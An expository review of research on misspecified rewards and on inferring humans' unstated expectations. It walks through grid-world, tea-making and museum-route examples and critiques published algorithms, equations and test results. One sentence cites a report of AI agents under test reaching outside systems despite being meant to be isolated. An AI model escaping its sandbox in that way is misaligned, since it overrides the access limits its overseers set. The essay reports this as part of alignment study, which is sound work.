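A robot can't work out the human's expectations from the reward without information about what the human predicted it would do. The same reward function, with 1 for the near prize and 10 for the far one, could come from a human who wants the far prize and expects an optimal robot, or from one who wants the near prize and expects a two-step robot.

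Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a similar result about people's own actions. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. Even an observer who knows the person's policy in every situation can't determine which reward function and planner produced it, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

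The usual workaround is to assume that people are noisily rational, but this fails when their mistakes are systematic. Suppose a person values the far prize at 10 and the near one at 1, but never looks more than two steps ahead and so always goes to the near one. An observer who assumes the noisy model with β = 1 and two policies would expect someone with those values to go to the near prize only 0.7% of the time. After ten visits to the fork, the observer will be almost certain that the person prefers the near prize, and further visits will strengthen this mistaken belief.

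Another idea is to choose the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They show that three absurd explanations are always close to the simplest. For the person at the fork, these are:

- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule that says "go near".
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever action they in fact take, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
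- The person gets a reward of −1 for whatever action they take, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

All three explanations are short because a program can compute the policy from any correct explanation and then add a few lines. The reward in the second explanation is the one that let the human instruct a robot with any look-ahead. The policy is already written into this reward, which makes reward design easy but also means the reward gives no information about what the person wants.

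The same method shows that reversing both the reward and the planner in a correct explanation adds almost nothing to its length. A person who pursues some reward imperfectly can also be described as pursuing the opposite reward with the opposite planner. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't remove the problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is considerably longer than the absurd ones. They argue that it has to specify the size of every human bias, that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person, and that nobody has found a simple method for making such judgements. I find this the weakest part of the paper. These arguments show that a reasonable explanation is long, but human behaviour is also complicated, and the shortest program that generates it might well use the person's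 actual goals and habits of thought. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one, since they would have to contain it.

A preference for simplicity works well in physics, even though the argument might seem to apply there too. One could "explain" the history of the universe by putting everything that ever happens into the initial conditions and leaving the laws of nature empty. But a physicist can test rival laws with new experiments, whereas the observer here already knows what the person would do in every situation, so no further observation could separate one explanation from another. The reversed explanation is a problem even if the conjecture is false, because it is so close in length to the original that the choice of programming language may decide which is shorter.

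Asking people what they want still requires assumptions, because speech is also behaviour, and the observer has to assume that the speaker is sincere and knows their own mind. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and hold that people must share some of them, because people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. The details of how someone decides can also help. In one of their examples, Alice calls a bet at poker, either because she wants the money and trusts the odds, or because she wants Bob to win and has judged from his manner that he has the better hand. An observer who knew which calculation she made could work out what she wanted, provided that they could tell what each part of it referred to.

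Mechergui and Sreedharan's assumption that the human anticipates exactly the optimal policies serves the same purpose, and it can be false. At the fork, every optimal policy takes the far prize and none takes the near one, so their algorithm would treat the far prize as a possible goal and the near prize as possibly forbidden. A policy can reach the far prize while avoiding the near one, so the robot would go to the far prize without asking any questions.

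## Expectations the human leaves unsaid: the cup of tea and the museum route

The human at the fork wrote down a reward for each prize and misjudged how the robot would respond. People also leave expectations out of their instructions, often because they can't imagine the robot violating them. The robot may well violate them if the robot domain differs from the human domain.

### A cup of tea and a ladder

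In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan describe a user who asks a household robot for a cup of tea and expects it to use good leaves. The robot's shortest plan uses the nearest leaves, poor ones at the bottom of the kitchen cupboard. The user also suggests a plan in which the robot fetches a ladder, puts it next to the cupboard, climbs it, takes the good leaves and makes the tea. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders.

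In the paper's deterministic world, a state is a set of facts, such as "the tea is made" or "the ladder is next to the cupboard". Each action requires certain facts, and makes some facts true and others false. A goal is also a set of facts, and any state that contains all of them achieves it. The user's stated goal is misaligned if some plan in the robot domain achieves it without achieving everything the user wants. This definition is stricter than that of a misspecified reward because it applies to every plan, not only optimal ones.

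The robot can't carry out the user's plan, but it can simulate the plan in the human domain, which Mechergui and Sreedharan assume it knows. The simulation ends in a state where the tea is made with good leaves and water, the ladder is next to the cupboard, and the robot has used the ladder. If the plan would give the user everything they want, every missing goal is among these facts, but the robot still has to find out which of them matter to the user.

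The agent first checks whether it can make all the facts true at once. If it can, it does so without asking the user anything. Here it can't, because it would have to use the ladder, so it asks the user about one fact at a time.

A user who wants tea wouldn't think to add that it should be made with water, so the robot would not learn this by asking a general question such as "Is tea all you want?" But the user could easily answer if the robot asked whether they would mind tea made without water. Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore assume that people can recognise what they want when asked about it, even if they can't list it.

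The robot stops asking when it can achieve every fact the user hasn't ruled out, or when it can't achieve all the facts the user has insisted on, in which case it reports that no plan exists. In this example, the outcome depends on whether the user cares about the ladder. If not, the robot can get the good leaves some other way, and it keeps the water without asking about it.

### Which fact to ask about first

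To choose its questions, the robot estimates how likely each fact f is to be one of the user's goals. It compares the length of the user's plan with that of the shortest plan, in the human domain, that achieves both the stated goal and f:

P(f is a goal) ∝ exp(−β · |length of the user's plan − length of the shortest plan with f|)

The idea is that a fact is probably a goal if it explains why the user suggested such a long plan. Suppose the user's plan has five steps and making tea with the nearest leaves takes two. With β = 1, the formula gives these weights:

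| Fact | Steps in the shortest plan with it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The tea contains good leaves | 5 | 1 |
| The robot has used the ladder | 5 | 1 |
| The ladder is next to the cupboard | 4 | 0.37 |
| The tea contains water | 2 | 0.05 |

Water gets the lowest weight because it adds no steps. Anything else the user considers unavoidable also adds no steps, so the formula gives the least weight to the expectations people are least likely to state. This affects only the order of the questions, since the robot always asks about a fact before giving it up.

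The final ranking also depends on how much an answer would settle. Under the published formula, the ladder should come first, and one question should be enough, whatever the answer. But Mechergui and Sreedharan report an average of 4.2 questions and a maximum of 8 over ten runs of this example. If there were eight facts to ask about, a random order would reach the ladder after 4.5 questions on average, so the ranking may not have worked as described.

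In the first version of the paper, Mechergui and Sreedharan simplify the ranking by assuming that the robot can combine any facts it can achieve separately. This assumption fails if, for example, the robot can serve the tea hot or in the garden but not both. All questions then rank as equally useful. The robot still reaches the right conclusion, because it checks whether it can achieve the facts together before it stops.

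### How hard the problem is

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that deciding whether the robot can satisfy the user with a given number of questions is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial memory, and researchers generally believe that some of those problems take more than polynomial time.

The proof uses an ordinary planning problem as the robot domain. In the human domain, a single magic action achieves the goal, and the user suggests that action as the plan. The robot may ask about every fact, so it can learn the goal, but it can satisfy the user only if the original planning problem has a solution. Planning is PSPACE-hard, so the new problem is too.

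Mechergui and Sreedharan take this as evidence that alignment remains hard even without reward functions. The proof doesn't quite support that, because all the difficulty comes from planning. If the robot could ask unlimited questions, it could ask about every fact in the expected final state and then plan once, so finding out what the user wants would add little to the difficulty.

### Tests of the tea method

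Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 problems from planning competitions. For each one, they removed a fact from the goal to get the stated goal, and randomly deleted requirements and negative effects of actions to get the human domain. The simulated users therefore always overestimated what the robot could do.

In 13 of the 25 problems, the robot asked nothing because it could achieve the whole expected final state. In the other 12 combined, it asked about an average of 121 of the 192 possible facts, or 63%. Most of the reduction in questions therefore came from the initial check. The researchers compared their method only with asking about everything, so the results don't show whether the ranking helped. In one problem, the robot asked about 29.3 of 55 facts on average. If a single fact stood in the way, asking in random order would have taken 28 questions on average.

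Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave a version of this problem to four language models. Each model saw both domains, the user's plan, and the incomplete goal, and had to name the user's full goal. None asked a question unprompted, although the prompt did ask for an answer. The researchers then told three of the models to ask questions first, with another language model playing the user. Gemma-4-26B found exactly the missing goals in 55% of block-stacking problems, up from 18%, but Qwen3.5-27B's share in a planetary rover domain fell from 56% to 52%. After asking questions, both models also more often added goals that the user didn't have. The simulated user often listed its goals outright, so the second test is weak evidence of how well the models infer unsaid ones.

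A related test covers requirements that an agent could discover by looking around, such as privacy limits. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 language models on 205 scenarios with such requirements in simulated worlds, and the best model passed 48.3% of them.

### The museum route

The user who wanted tea suggested a plan, but a user may give only a goal. In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) consider a tourist who names only a destination, an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects to cross the river and pass through the city centre. The robot plans a metro journey that misses both.

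In the human domain, the river crossing and the city centre are bottleneck states, which every path from the start to the goal passes through. An implicit subgoal is a bottleneck in the human domain that the human also wants the robot to visit. The tourist may want to see the centre but not care about a car park on the way, even if both are bottlenecks. Because of the metro, neither the centre nor the car park is a bottleneck in the robot domain.

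The tourist has no reason to mention the subgoals, as a small example shows. Suppose the road leads from the hotel over a bridge and through the centre to the museum in three steps, while the metro takes two. The robot can't stop on the way, the reward is 1 for each step at the museum, and the discount factor is 0.9. In the human domain, the road is the only way to reach the museum. It passes both landmarks and gives a discounted return of 7.29. The reward is human-sufficient, and a bonus for crossing the bridge would not change the route the human expects. In the robot domain, the metro gives a return of 8.1, so the robot takes it.

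Any bonus above 0.9 for crossing the bridge would make the robot take the road, because the bonus arrives one step into the journey and 7.29 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1. The tourist could write this bonus but has no reason to. A penalty above 0.9 for entering the metro would also work, but someone who has never heard of the metro can't write one.

In the reverse case, the human never penalised the puddle because they thought the robot couldn't get there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a real example of behaviour thought impossible, in which AI agents under test reached outside systems although they were supposed to be isolated.

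### From landmarks to questions

The robot doesn't know exactly what the tourist believes, so it starts with a set of possible human domains and collects the bottlenecks from all of them. To test whether a state is a bottleneck, it penalises that state by more than the goal is worth. If the best plan still has a positive value, some path to the goal avoids the state, so it isn't a bottleneck. The test depends only on which moves are possible, not on their probabilities. The robot can therefore treat each possible outcome of an action as a separate action with a guaranteed result, which reduces even an infinite set of human domains to a finite one.

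Tulli and colleagues call the need for such a set a weak assumption, because the set could include every possible human domain. If it did, every state would be a candidate, since for any place in the city you can imagine a map where the only road to the museum runs through it. To ask fewer questions, the robot has to know something about what the tourist believes.

Next, the robot looks for the largest sets of candidates that a single policy can visit on the way to the goal. As with the two checkpoints, it adds a record of the visited candidates to the state and rewards reaching the goal only if the record is complete. Suppose the tourist believes the only road passes the harbour, the bridge and the centre. In the robot domain, the harbour road is closed, one bus crosses the bridge, another goes through the centre, and no route does both. The largest achievable sets are the bridge alone and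 the centre alone.

Under the definitions in *Expectation Alignment*, a robot that tosses a coin to choose between the two buses counts as visiting both places, because each has an occupancy frequency above 0. Tulli and colleagues rule this out by requiring every trip that reaches the museum to pass through all the implicit subgoals.

Finally, the robot plans its questions to keep their expected number as low as possible. In this example, it starts with the harbour:

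- If the tourist wants to see the harbour, the robot reports that no route will do.
- If not, it asks about the bridge. A tourist who doesn't need the bridge gets the bus through the centre, with no further question.
- If the tourist does want the bridge, the robot asks about the centre. It takes the bus over the bridge if the answer is no, and reports that no route will do if the answer is yes.

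In the preprint, Tulli and colleagues treat yes and no answers as equally likely, so the robot asks 1 + ½ × (1 + ½) = 1.75 questions on average. It would average at least 2.25 if it asked about the bridge first, and asking about everything takes 3.

They prove that it is always best to ask first about candidates that no policy can visit. This holds when yes and no are equally likely, because such a question then has an even chance of ending the conversation at once, and no other question can do better. The published version omits this assumption, and without it the theorem is false. Suppose the tourist wants the bridge with probability 99%, the centre with probability 99% and the harbour with probability 1%, all independently. Asking about the bridge and then the centre almost always reveals that no route will do, so this order takes about 2.0 questions on average, while starting with the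 harbour takes about 3.0.

### Tests of the museum method

Tulli and colleagues tested the method on small grids with simulated users, whose beliefs about the obstacles differed from the robot's. They ran each configuration three times. On 8×8 grids, the robot asked 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 when it asked about every bottleneck. But in Four Rooms, a grid of rooms connected by doorways, it asked 3.2 questions with either method.

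The reported 8×8 figures are the same for a plain maze, a grid with puddles and a grid with valuable and dangerous rocks. Puddles and rocks change the rewards but not the possible moves, so they can't affect which states are bottlenecks. If the layouts were also the same, the three grids amounted to a single test. Finding the achievable sets for a grid of only 64 cells took about five minutes per run on a 64-core server.

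The reduction in questions was smaller on smaller grids. On 4×4 grids, the robot asked between 2.0 and 3.3 questions on average, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 when it asked about everything. The published table lists a reduction of 0% for Four Rooms at this size, although the counts beside it are 2.0 and 3.7.

The published version adds a study with 54 people. Each participant imagined either taking a trip to a museum or asking for coffee. Those imagining the trip wanted to pass the port and thought they couldn't avoid taking a ferry. Those imagining the coffee request thought the robot could reach only dark roast beans. Participants then watched one robot ask about everything (22 questions for the trip, 5 for the coffee) and another ask a single question. 37 of the 54 said they would buy the robot that asked a single question.

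This shows that most people prefer fewer questions, but not that the method finds expectations people already hold, because the scenarios supplied the false beliefs. Participants' answers to questions about the task matched the robot's best plan only 68.1% of the time. Tulli and colleagues take this as a sign that the participants' assumptions differed from the robot's, but some mismatches may be mistakes, and the method assumes that people always answer correctly.

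### When no policy can meet the expectation

The tourist on the metro and the tourist who wants to see the closed harbour will both be disappointed. A suitable reward exists for the first tourist, but the human has no reason to write it. The robot can correct this once it learns about the missing subgoal. No reward would help the second tourist, just as none would help with the locked door in the hall.

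The tea example can fail in this second way too. Suppose the only good leaves are on the top shelf, which the robot can't reach without a ladder. The user gives a reward of 1 for each step after the robot has served good tea and 0.2 for each step after it has served poor tea. With a discount factor of 0.9, the five-step plan with the ladder is worth 5.9 in the human domain and poor tea is worth 1.62, so the reward is human-sufficient. In the robot domain, good tea has an occupancy frequency of 0 under every policy, so the robot would make poor tea even if the reward for good tea were 100.

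The robot can't tell from its calculation that something has gone wrong, because there is always an optimal policy and the robot has found it. To notice the problem, it needs to know the expectation itself. It can then maximise the occupancy frequency of good tea instead of the reward, find that the maximum is 0, and tell the user so. If there are several expectations, it has to check them together, because the bridge and the centre are each possible alone but not together.

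Both methods can end with such a report. In the harbour example, if yes and no are equally likely, the robot reports failure five times out of eight. Mechergui and Sreedharan did not test this outcome, because the true goals in their tests came from competition problems that the robot could solve.

Their algorithm reports only that no plan exists, even if a single fact is the cause. Naming that fact would be more useful, because the user could then accept poor tea, fetch the good leaves themselves or learn that the robot can't climb. The robot can't make that choice for them, because an expectation set doesn't rank expectations by which to give up first.

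Zhang, Durfee and Singh also count a proof that nothing works as a proper result. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, their robot asks about as few side effects as possible until it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. Their earlier paper, *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, argues that a robot should change only features of its surroundings that the user has explicitly permitted it to change. The user then doesn't have to foresee every kind of damage, since anything they fail to mention is off limits. This rule would stop a robot from breaking light bulbs to darken a room, but it wouldn't help the tourist, who can miss the city centre without the robot changing anything there.

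## Inferring expectations from a flawed reward: the grid-world tests

In the tea and museum examples, the users gave the robot a plan or a destination. A robot given only a reward function, which may be wrong, can still work out what behavior that reward would have produced in the world its designer had in mind. Inverse reward design uses that behavior to infer a better reward. *Expectation Alignment* presents an algorithm that uses it to infer which states the human wants the robot to visit or avoid, and that asks the human when the robot can't meet all of these expectations.

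### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to drive to a target across dirt and grass. She rewards it for getting there quickly and staying off the grass. Later the robot comes across lava, which Alice never thought of, so her reward includes no penalty for driving into it.

They propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about a true reward. The environment Alice had in mind is the training environment. The better a reward's results there by her true standards, the more likely she is to write it:

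P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

V is how well the robot would do in the training environment, as measured by the true reward, if it followed the written reward. As in the noisy-rational model, β controls how reliably the person picks the better option. To turn these weights into probabilities, the robot divides each one by the sum of the weights for all the rewards Alice could have written.

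Suppose the robot can cross a lawn in 4 steps or go round it in 6, and each step subtracts 1 from the true value. At first, the robot thinks it equally likely that Alice minds about the grass, in which case crossing it subtracts another 4, or that she doesn't. She can write a reward with a grass penalty, which sends the robot round, or one without, which sends it across. These rewards lead to true values of −6 and −8 if she minds, and −6 and −4 if she doesn't. With β = 1, she writes the penalty with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88 if she minds and 0.12 if she doesn't. If the robot sees the penalty, it therefore becomes 88% sure that she minds.

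Her reward gives no such evidence about lava. The training environment contains no lava, so how bad lava really is makes no difference to V, and the robot's beliefs about it don't change. This is the method's main advantage, because a robot that took the reward literally would treat the missing penalty as a penalty of zero.

Summing over possible rewards takes a lot of computation because the robot has to solve a planning problem for each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One uses a random sample of rewards. In the other, the robot works out the best behaviour for the written reward in the training environment, then treats that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times.

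### Planning for the worst case

The robot now has many candidate rewards and must choose a route. If it maximises the average reward, it may still drive into the lava. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, and the robot assigns a 20% chance that a lava cell adds a penalty of 10 and an 80% chance that it adds none. A short cut takes 4 steps and crosses one lava cell, and a detour takes 8 steps and avoids the lava. The short cut has an average penalty of 4 + 2 = 6, compared with 8 for the detour, so a robot that maximises the average reward takes the short cut. In the worst case the short cut's penalty is 14, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

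Worst-case planning needs a reference point, and the choice can change which plan is best. Suppose routes A and B are worth 3 and 2 under one candidate reward, and 10 and 12 under another. A has the better worst case, 3 against 2. But if the robot measures both routes against B, A is worth 1 or −2 and B is always worth 0, so B has the better worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, and the typical behaviour in the training environment worked best. They also let the robot assume the worst candidate reward separately at each step. This method is more cautious, but it worked better with a limited sample of candidates.

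A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that might be good, such as a giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to handling wrong objectives.

### The lava test

The method was tested on grids with simulated designers. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also contained 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava, but the reward's weight on it was arbitrary. In another version, two sensors agreed during training, but during testing lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other.

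The harder versions gave the robot no lava detector. Each cell produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer wanted rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of these three terrains. The samples included no lava, so its reward was whatever the fitted formula produced.

The tests measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. Inverse reward design with worst-case planning lowered that share in both simple versions and when the designer fitted the reward directly to the 50 numbers. This method and the literal robot both did worse when the designer first trained a classifier for the three known terrains and put rewards on its output. The classifier could label lava as the target, and the robot had to detect the problem from the labels alone.

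### What stays the same between the environments

Inverse reward design assumes that the true reward is the same in the training environment and the new one, so a step on grass is equally bad for Alice in both. It assumes that the robot has features, such as terrain types or sensor readings, that can express this reward. It also assumes that the robot knows the training environment and that Alice judged correctly, or nearly so, how the robot would behave there under the reward she wrote.

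If the human is wrong about the domain, the human's version of it can replace the training environment. The method then needs a single reward that suits both domains, but none exists in the example with a hub between two checkpoints. Every reward that explains the human's choice well makes C2 the better trip, so the robot keeps returning to C2 and never visits C1.

The formula's result also depends on which rewards the human could have written. Suppose Alice minds the robot crossing the grass, but her software has no way to penalise it. She writes the only reward available, which sends the robot across the lawn. Her choice gives no evidence about her wishes, so the robot's belief should stay at 50%. A robot that thinks she could have added a penalty will become 88% sure that she doesn't mind.

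*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies errors of this kind. It lists written rewards among the cases where the robot has to guess the human's options, but its experiments use demonstrations on grids with lava. In one, the simulated human considered only routes that end at the goal, and so had to demonstrate a long route through lava. The robot assumed that a route avoiding the lava without reaching the goal was also available to the human, and it drew badly wrong conclusions about the reward. In experiments with random sets of options, the median loss was zero for every type of error, but a few losses were very large. The worst occurred when the human's and robot's sets each contained options the other lacked, and the human's set lacked the best option.

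### Two lists of states

The algorithm in *Expectation Alignment* doesn't require information about which other rewards the human could have written. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the written reward is human-sufficient, that the robot knows the human domain, and that the human anticipates exactly the optimal policies. They also allow only two kinds of requirement in the expectation set, forbidden states (occupancy of 0) and goal states (occupancy above 0).

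From the reward and the human domain, the robot computes two lists:

- **Possibly forbidden:** states that no optimal policy visits in the human domain.
- **Possible goals:** states that every optimal policy visits in the human domain.

Every forbidden state must be on the first list, because the human would have rejected a reward with an optimal policy that enters it. Every goal must be on the second, because the human would also have rejected a reward with an optimal policy that misses it. Both lists usually contain other states too, such as cells that happen to be off the route in the first list and cells that happen to be on it in the second.

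The robot can't infer the lists directly from the reward values, because people often reward a state only to guide the robot towards something else. They may also give no reward or penalty to states they think the robot is bound to visit or can't reach.

To build the lists, the robot solves two linear programs for each state. One looks for the policy that spends the most time in the state while still achieving the optimal value. If that time is zero, the state is possibly forbidden. The other looks for a policy with the optimal value that never visits the state, and if there is none, the state is a possible goal. (As printed, Equation 3 adds up only the rewards from the starting state when it checks for the optimal value. The proof in the appendix uses the rewards from all states, as it should.)

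The robot then turns to its own domain and looks for a policy that avoids all the states on the first list and visits all those on the second. It gives each listed state s a slack variable d(s) of at least 0, which measures how far the policy violates the requirement. With a correction explained below, the linear program is:

minimise the sum of all d(s), subject to

x(s) = d(s) for each possibly forbidden state

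x(s) + d(s) ≥ ε for each possible goal

If every slack is 0, the robot follows the policy. Otherwise it asks whether it needs to avoid or visit the states with positive slack. If the answer is yes, the requirement becomes a fixed constraint, and if it is no, the robot drops it. The robot then solves the program again. It stops when it finds a policy with no slack or when the fixed constraints have no solution.

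### A grid of four cells

Suppose a robot starts in the bottom left cell of a 2×2 grid. The tiles are to its right, a rug is above it and the exit is diagonally opposite. The human believes that the robot can reach the exit from the tiles but that a wall blocks the way from the rug. In the robot domain, the wall is instead between the tiles and the exit, and the way from the rug is open. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each step at the exit, where it stays permanently, and the discount factor is 0.9.

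In the human domain, the only optimal route goes over the tiles to the exit. The rug may therefore be forbidden, and the start, the tiles and the exit are possible goals.

In the robot domain, the robot can't reach the exit without crossing the rug. With ε = 0.01, ignoring the exit would add 0.01 of slack. An exit share of 0.01 requires a rug share of only 0.0011, because the robot stays at the exit once it gets there. The program's solution therefore includes a little time on the rug, and the robot asks whether it needs to avoid the rug.

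If the human says no, the robot can meet all the remaining requirements by turning towards the tiles on about one in ten visits to the start and towards the rug on the others. The robot never asks whether the human cares about the tiles, so it may make pointless trips there.

If the human says yes, the exit is out of reach. The robot then asks whether it needs to visit the exit, and if the human says yes again, it reports that there is no solution.

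The algorithm also solves the problem with the hub, where no reward on single steps works in both domains. Every optimal policy in the human domain visits C1, C2 and the hub, so all three are possible goals. The robot looks for a policy that visits all of them in its own domain and finds, without asking any questions, that it must go from the hub to C1.

### A constraint that always holds

In Equation 4, Mechergui and Sreedharan print the constraint on possible goals with 0 where the program above has ε. Occupancies and slacks are never negative, so every policy satisfies that constraint. On the four-cell grid, the robot could go back and forth between the start and the tiles forever without touching the rug. Every slack would then be 0, and the algorithm would return this policy without making a query.

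Equation 5, which covers goals that the human has confirmed, has the same slip. Even if the human insisted on the exit, the robot would not discover that it can't get there. *Handling Reward Misspecification in the Presence of Expectation Mismatch* (Sreedharan and Mechergui, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, has both constraints in the same form. A robot on a grid can usually stay where it starts, so the printed program would hardly ever lead to a question. The published test results include questions for every type of grid, so the software presumably used a stricter constraint.

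A linear program can't require a value to be strictly above 0, so a working version needs a positive threshold. Zhang and colleagues had included one in their method for finding a safe policy, after noting that their robot could otherwise avoid all side effects by staying in place.

A threshold that is too high could make a good route look like a failure. With a discount factor of 0.9, a cell that the robot passes once at step 22 has an occupancy frequency of 0.0098. Opposite corners of a 12×12 grid are 22 steps apart, so a threshold of 0.01 is already too high for such a route. If the threshold is very low, a robot that hardly ever sets off can meet it. One remedy is to choose a low threshold and then solve a further program that maximises the written reward among the policies without slack. On the four-cell grid, this gives the exit a share of 0.79, compared with 0.81 for going there directly.

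The sum of the slacks is also a poor measure of how many questions the robot will have to ask. Because it adds up time, a route that passes briefly through five doubtful cells can have a lower sum than one that stays a little longer in a single doubtful cell. The robot then asks five questions when one might have been enough.

### The tests

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five types of grid. In Walkway, the robot can use a moving walkway that the human doesn't know about. In Obstacles and Puddle, the human may be wrong about where the obstacles or terrain types are. In Four Rooms, the human may think the robot can't use certain doors, and in Maze, the human may be wrong about which paths are open. The robot had to reach a goal and avoid some randomly chosen cells. For each type, the researchers used four grid sizes, with five random instances of each size. A simulated user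 answered every question from the true expectation set.

The table shows the averages for the largest grid of each type. The last column gives the number of expectations that a simplified version of inverse reward design broke.

| Grid | Questions | Time (seconds) | Expectations broken by the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway, 11×11 | 14.25 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles, 11×11 | 11.75 | 135 | 6.0 |
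| Four Rooms, 12×12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle, 11×11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze, 9×9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

The robot asked about at most roughly 12% of the cells on these grids. The number of questions depends on how often the robot's best routes conflict with the lists, not just on grid size. In Puddle, the number fell from 5 on the 7×7 grid to 2.4 on the 11×11 grid.

The reported averages don't fit five instances per size. The number of questions in a run is a whole number, so five runs can't average 14.25. On the 3×3 maze, the reported average of 1.66 questions and standard deviation of 0.57 match three runs with 1, 2 and 2 questions. Mechergui and Sreedharan don't explain the discrepancy. If they left out instances that the algorithm couldn't solve, the averages describe only the easier ones. The number of questions also varied widely between runs. On the 9×9 Walkway grid, the average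 was 4.5 and the standard deviation was 4.8.

### How much the comparison shows

The simplified competing method left out the inference that defines inverse reward design. It gave a high reward to every possible goal and a negative reward to every possibly forbidden state, then maximised the total. It did not assign probabilities to candidate rewards or plan for the worst case.

Such a reward can fail for reasons unrelated to inverse reward design. On the four-cell grid, let each possible goal earn 1 and the rug −1. The start counts as a possible goal because every policy visits it. Staying there is worth 10, while crossing the rug to the exit is worth 1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 8.2, so the robot stays. Even if the human were right about the walls, every cell on the route would earn 1, and staying at the start would be as good as going to the exit. A robot that never reaches its goal breaks one expectation,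 and the average number of violations is close to one in each of Four Rooms, Puddle and Maze. That may be a coincidence, but it would be worth checking before attributing the violations to inference.

The rival also couldn't ask questions, while the other robot could check any doubtful cell against the truth. A fairer test would let both robots ask. The reported times are hard to compare too, because the rival's time of less than a second on every grid excludes the time spent computing the two lists that both robots used.

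The other comparison method was minimax-regret querying, which Zhang and colleagues developed to avoid side effects. Their robot changes only what the user has permitted. In the basic version, it may ask one question, covering at most k features it is unsure about, such as doors or carpets. It chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret.

Suppose a robot has a safe route worth 2 and may ask about one feature. Permission to cross the carpet would give it a route worth 10, and permission to open a door would give it one worth 6. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that only the door was allowed, so it gets 2 when it could have had 6, a regret of 4. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that only the carpet was allowed, for a regret of 8. It therefore asks about the carpet.

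To find the features worth asking about, the robot computes its best policy for different combinations of permitted and forbidden changes. With n relevant features, this can require solving up to 2ⁿ planning problems. Mechergui and Sreedharan marked all features as uncertain and let the robot ask about two. It solved no instances within 30 minutes, which they attribute to the exponential number of policies.

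That explanation is convincing for the larger grids but not for the smallest one. If each cell of a 3×3 maze is one feature, there are only 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The paper's algorithm solved about 20 linear programs for this maze in 5.9 seconds, or roughly 0.3 seconds each. At that speed, solving one for each combination would take less than three minutes. The feature encoding may have made each problem much larger, but the paper doesn't describe it.

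Minimax-regret querying was also a poor match for the task. As Zhang and colleagues later pointed out, it assumes that the robot already has a safe policy and needs a better one. Their later method drops this assumption. In one of their examples, a robot can reach a switch by two routes, one that changes features 1 and 2 and another that changes features 1 and 3. Feature 1 has a 0.5 probability of being free to change, and features 2 and 3 each have a 0.6 probability. Asking about feature 1 first takes 1.7 questions on average, because both routes are ruled out if the answer is no. The algorithm in *Expectation Alignment* asks about every doubtful state on its chosen route together. If it were told in advance that it had to reach the switch, it would ask 2.2 questions on average here. Mechergui and Sreedharan didn't include the later method in their comparison.

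### What the guarantee depends on

Mechergui and Sreedharan report no count of broken expectations for their own algorithm because they say it can't break any. This is true under their assumptions if the threshold is positive, because the real forbidden states and goals are always on the lists, and the robot drops one only if the user says it doesn't matter. But a robot that reports "no solution" also breaks no expectations, and the results don't show how often that happened.

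The guarantee also depends on the robot having the right human domain. Suppose the human on the four-cell grid wants the rug kept clean but believes a wall blocks the route across it, and so has no reason to mention it. If the robot wrongly thinks the human knows this route is open, both routes to the exit look optimal in its version of the human domain. The robot then leaves the rug off its list of possibly forbidden states and crosses it without asking. It could avoid this by building lists for several possible human domains and combining them, as Tulli and colleagues combined landmarks from different maps, but it would have to ask more questions. A wrong planning function causes the same problem, as when the human at the fork expected a robot that looks only two steps ahead.

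The written reward also has to be human-sufficient. If the human overlooked an optimal policy that enters a forbidden cell, that cell is not on the list. Mechergui and Sreedharan don't explain how they generated the written rewards for their tests, so we can't tell much from the results about how well the algorithm would work with a carelessly written one.

True answers may be the hardest condition to meet. The simulated user knew exactly which cells were forbidden, but a real user who is wrong about where the puddle is may say that the robot needn't avoid a wet cell because they think it is dry. To prevent this mistake, the robot would have to ask about the puddle rather than the cell. Inverse reward design already describes states by features like terrain type, and one question about a type of terrain could also replace dozens of questions about individual cells.

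## Experiments with people who misunderstand the agent they instruct

The researchers gave the simulated users in the grid-world tests false beliefs. Experiments with people can show whether such beliefs change the instructions they give an agent. Most of these experiments collect feedback on behaviour, such as a choice between two routes. The main evidence on written rewards comes from a study of 30 experts, many of whom wrote bad rewards for a very simple task.

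### Stable ground and slippery ground

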